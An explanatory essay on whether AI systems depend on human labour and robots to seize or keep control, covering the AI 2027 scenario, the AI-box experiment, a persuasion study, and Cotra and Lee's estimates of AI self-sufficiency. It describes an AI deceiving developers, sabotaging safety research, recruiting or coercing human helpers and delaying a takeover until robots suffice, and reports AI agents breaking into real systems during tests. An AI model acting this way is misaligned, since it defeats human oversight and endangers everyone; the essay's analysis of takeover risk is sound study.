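A reader's comment on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, makes step 2 concrete by quoting the claim that few if any robots are agile enough to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Except for driving, the claim matches what robots could do in late 2026. The argument is strong because it applies even to a very intelligent AI, which would still need somebody to carry out its plan for replacing a transformer.

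### Existing machines, new robots and human helpers

Amodei argues that AI systems without bodies could still take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that they could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to do physical work.

Although existing machines are available immediately, they are poorly suited to step 2, because a hijacked car can block a road but can't repair a power line. New robots could eventually do the repairs, but somebody has to build them first. So in the early stages, Amodei's case depends mostly on the people in his footnote.

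Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reach a more extreme conclusion in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. According to the book's blurb, a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. Yudkowsky and Soares still accept part of the reassuring argument. According to The Spectator, they think a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and might have to manipulate them.

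The magazine illustrates this with an experiment Yudkowsky ran in 2002. A person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to talk a volunteer into letting it out, with nothing of value to offer. At least two volunteers opened the box, although they had been told the AI was dangerous. This is weak evidence because there were very few volunteers, nothing real was at stake, and Yudkowsky never published the conversations.

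The chess comparison also leaves out differences in starting resources, since both chess players begin with the same pieces. A program that starts without its queen can lose to a good human player, and a system without hands starts with a similarly large disadvantage. Still, it might not need exceptional intelligence to overcome this. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then win if they worked together.

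AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has the most detailed account of how a system might get from a data centre to an army of robots. In the worse of its two endings, a fictional AI called Agent-5 secretly works towards goals that its developers did not choose. The main steps are:

1. In late 2027, Agent-5 wins the trust of company leaders and American officials, mostly by giving them excellent advice.
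2. In 2028, the United States and China each set up special economic zones for fast military production, with AI as the central planner.
3. Workers move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 tells them how to build the factories, step by step, through phones and augmented-reality glasses.
4. By the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month.
5. In 2030, after a sham peace deal between the American and Chinese systems, their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

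Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo also mentions a possible step toward a robot economy, in which an AI coaches unskilled workers through construction by phone.

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. If each of a story's ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of happening. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they considered many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one. Still, the scenario shows a gap in the reassuring argument. People may well keep the decisive power until robots are common, but they might also make robots common themselves, to get money and weapons.

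### Great damage and lasting control

The reassuring argument also doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm that have different physical requirements. A system could do enormous damage in a few days and then stop working, but to stay in control for decades, it would need somebody or something to keep its machines running.

| | Great damage | Lasting control with human workers | Lasting control without people |
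|---|---|---|---|
| What does the physical work | Networks, existing machines and perhaps a few helpers | A large human workforce | Robots |
| How long it has to continue | Days to months | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| What could prevent it | Good defences and quick repairs | People who refuse to work or cut the power | A shortage of working robots, chips or energy |

Software has already caused great damage without any robots. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by one White House estimate. It halted work at some port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk. But Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers in ten days, because it still had electricity, spare equipment and staff who could do the physical work. People can limit how long such damage lasts by making repairs, but they can't undo deaths. In the summer of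 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so AI systems can already act outside the environments their developers mean to keep them in.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the research organisation METR, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks (Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*). Human dictators also depend on other people to repair power lines and guard prisons, and would soon lose power if everyone refused. Dictators stay in power because each worker and guard has reasons to keep cooperating, and an AI system would have to give people such reasons too.

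### How well can AI persuade people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI could persuade people. The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first, people in Britain rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

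The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then spent eight hours coaching 43 of them, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
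|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

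The last experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. A system that talks to the same people every day might avoid this decline, but the experiments didn't test that.

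Giving 21 pence to a well-known charity is also very different from helping a machine do something dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger in 10,000 would agree to commit a serious crime for an AI system, and that one in 100 would report the request. The system would then be reported about 100 times for each helper it recruited. Better persuasion would improve this ratio, but the improvement would have to be enormous before the system could safely recruit in the open.

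People deliver parcels, install equipment and rent out buildings for customers they have never met, and seldom ask what the customer ultimately wants. So an AI system would probably get more help by paying for innocent-looking tasks than by converting people to its cause. It would still need another way to get tasks done that look suspicious or require rare skills. In the laboratory trial, for example, few novices finished the core tasks even with AI advice.

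### What self-sufficiency would take

Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. Cotra sets a demanding standard: if every person suddenly dropped dead, the AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely. To meet it, they would need to:

- operate and repair power stations, the grid and the buildings that house their chips
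- mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips
- build and repair the robots that do all of this
- find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones run out
- deal with heat and pollution from their own industry, and with rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

AI systems could manage without new chips for a while. At first they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, and existing chips might last for years. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about half would still work after six and a half years. Keeping the electricity on would be much more urgent, since a power grid without operators, fuel deliveries or repair crews would probably fail within days or weeks.

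Whether AI meets the standard depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If companies kept using human crews at power stations, an AI capable of running the stations might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the power failed. Cotra doubts that companies would keep the crews for long, because replacing them would be cheaper and faster.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

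Lee is doubtful partly because chipmaking depends on tacit skill. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in the industry know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also identifies chip factories as the main difficulty, but suggests that robots might build the necessary infrastructure in about a year. That estimate is a guess, and the shortage of AI chips in 2026 is a reason to doubt it, since companies with enormous budgets could not expand production as fast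 as they wanted.

Cotra and Lee also discuss how many people an AI population would need if it could do everything else itself. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems would need tens of millions. She thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands, who would wear cameras on their heads and hear instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would stay much higher because the work is spread around the world. For example, a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work would still need someone there for the other 1%.

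Whether an AI system could keep control depends heavily on how many human workers it needs. It couldn't fool or threaten all of them for long if it needed tens of millions, and a strike by a small share could be enough to cause serious trouble. If it needed only a few hundred, they could be volunteers or prisoners.

### Dependence on people as a restraint

An AI system that needs people to keep it running has a strong reason not to kill them all or start a war that would wreck the power grid. Cotra points out that killing everyone before AI systems were self-sufficient would destroy those systems too.

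This restraint applies only to a system that acts to keep itself running and has judged its own needs correctly. It does little to prevent harm that leaves the grid and the workforce intact, such as theft or election rigging. It also offers no protection against a person who uses an AI system to cause destruction, since that person may not care what happens to the system afterwards.

Depending on people could also lead a system to postpone a conflict. In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions instead. Its successor waits until 2030 to act, long after most people have stopped worrying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the same date, explaining that AI would by then have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

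A system waiting for enough robots would behave much like a trustworthy one, giving good advice, curing diseases and following instructions. People could therefore learn little from years of good behaviour about which kind they had. In the scenario, people's trust grows with every week that passes without trouble, though it should stay about the same.

But waiting is also risky for the system. Its developers might replace it, or find out what it is doing by studying its internal workings. In the scenario, researchers find signs that Agent-5's predecessor is sabotaging safety research, and ask their company to stop using it. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

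That vote is fictional, but it illustrates what may be the weakest part of the reassuring argument. The committee could have physically switched the system off but decided not to. Needing people to do physical work restrains a system only if those people are willing to refuse, and the longer an economy relies on AI, the more it would lose if they did.

Dependence on people restrains governments too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Robots that did the work and the fighting would weaken that power, even if the AI controlling them did exactly what its owners wanted.

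### How fast could robots multiply?

If robots can build more robots, their numbers could grow exponentially. The time it takes to go from N₀ robots to N₁ is:

T = d × log₂(N₁/N₀)

Here d is the doubling time. Going from one million robots to one billion is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Time from one million to one billion |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years |
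| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2½ years |
| 2 weeks | About 5 months |

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated these speeds in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025). It expects growth in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then automated factories take over, and with today's physical technology they could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as some living things do.

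AI 2027 roughly checks the one-year figure by noting that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't build more car factories, and it buys its steel, chips and electricity from other companies. A proper estimate also has to include everything those companies need.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the US economy could grow if machines did all the work and the output went into making more machines. He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, with records of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He then calculates the growth rate using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann.

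A much simpler version of the calculation shows why the answer is so fast. Let K be the value of all the machines and buildings, Y what they produce in a year after replacing whatever wears out, and s the share of Y that goes into expansion. The doubling time is then about:

0.69 × K/(s × Y)

If K equals 1.2 years of output and all output goes into expansion, the economy doubles in ten months. If half goes to consumers, it doubles in 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for that case. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them.

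Binder's result is fairly robust within his assumptions. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would change the growth rate very little, because they are a small part of total output. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. Doing without fossil fuels would raise it to nearly two years. Growth would be slower in the first few years because almost none of the automated factories exist yet. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two the second.

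His most questionable assumption is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots well enough to do every industrial one. He argues that the hardware is already good enough, because people have used remote-controlled machines for decades to handle radioactive material, build structures under water and perform surgery. This is a good argument that poor control holds robots back more than poor hardware does. But those machines had technicians to maintain them, and they did jobs valuable enough to justify a high cost. Being good at remote work also doesn't yet make an AI good at controlling robots, because the AI models of late 2026 were much better at planning than at grasping.

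### Reasons to expect slower growth

Lee's main objection is that no robot is close to the human body in dexterity, reliability or cost of repair, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. That timeline is close to the estimates above, since growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings, and reaching a billion takes about 17. So Lee, Binder and Forethought roughly agree about how fast robots could multiply once the right kind exists, and disagree mainly about when it will exist.

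Reliability affects the number of robots as well as their usefulness. At a steady rate of production, the number in working order can't exceed the rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. Making a million robots a month would eventually give a workforce of 120 million if each lasted ten years, but never more than about 230,000 if each lasted a week.

How often robots break down also affects whether anyone would buy them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow might never pay for itself.

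Lee supports his view with the example of Starship, a company whose small delivery robots worked well when he visited six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. One company is a small sample, and a delivery robot is worth far less than one that could help make AI chips. But the example shows that a working machine can take many years to spread even when there is no obvious obstacle.

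Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI methods advance faster than companies turn them into products, and that people and organisations take even longer to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. AI spreads more slowly still where mistakes can kill people, as with self-driving cars.

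Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to change its surroundings. They doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable at less important tasks. If they are right, people will have many chances to notice problems and limit what AI controls. They would rather rely on restricted access, monitoring and resilient institutions than on predicting what a superintelligence would do.

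Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how such delays could spread progress over decades. If both AI research and automation run into bottlenecks, each small improvement in AI automates a little more of the economy, which then helps improve AI a little further. Cotra, by contrast, thinks regulation, habits and physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by at most a couple of years once AI is capable enough, because the industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate. Binder adds that if one country forbade robot factories, another would probably allow them and grow rich.

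The history of technology supports Narayanan and Kapoor on physical deployment, since factories, mines and power grids have always changed slowly. Their opponents have to argue that AI would be different because it would manage its own introduction. That may be true, but nobody has seen it happen in heavy industry. The slow pace of factories is much less reassuring about damage through networks, because a company can give an AI agent access to its computers in an afternoon. Requiring proven reliability also gives less protection against a system that behaves well only because it is waiting for a chance to do harm.

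### Would robot numbers be a useful warning sign?

AI systems may be able to do great damage without robots, so the number of robots would give almost no warning of it. It would make more sense to watch how well AI systems can break into computers, what access companies give them, and how often they act without authorisation.

Robots are a more useful sign of whether an AI system could hold lasting control without people. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with cheaper, specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A boom in humanoids would suggest that robots were starting to do the remaining work too. Even clumsy humanoids would count as a warning sign if they were cheap and dependable, since people could redesign equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

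Cotra would also track how quickly robot hands are improving, but above all she wants a map of everything that goes into producing AI, with a count of the people still needed. This is probably the better measure, because a few thousand specialised machines in power stations and chip factories might bring AI much closer to self-sufficiency than a million humanoid robots used only for demonstrations. The count would also be useful if an AI could take control while still relying on human workers, because it would show when the workforce had become small enough to coerce. Nobody appears to have made such a map.

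The faster the number of robots doubles, the less warning governments would get from tracking it. Suppose that self-sufficiency takes a billion robots and that governments agree to act when there are ten million. The number would still have to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, governments would have more than six years to respond, but at one a quarter they would have about 20 months. If ten million robots were enough for self-sufficiency, governments would have no time to respond.

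An AI system may find it harder to build robots quickly than to build them secretly. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* suggests that the robots and factories would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, which would be difficult to hide. But a system might not need to hide them. In AI 2027, everyone can see the robots, and most people are pleased because the robots are making them rich. There would also be no robot buildup to warn people if a very capable system skipped robots and developed something like artificial microbes, which Cotra thinks is hard to rule out.

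The reader who commented on Understanding AI took the same idea further and suggested banning robots that can do physical work only people can do now, so that computers still need us to maintain them. A ban would also protect jobs, but it would give up a great deal of wealth, safer work and help for people with disabilities. Every country able to build such robots would have to enforce it. A more modest rule could require human crews at power stations and data centres, with the means and the authority to shut them down. That would preserve people's ability to stop a system for longer, but somebody would still have to decide to use that ability.
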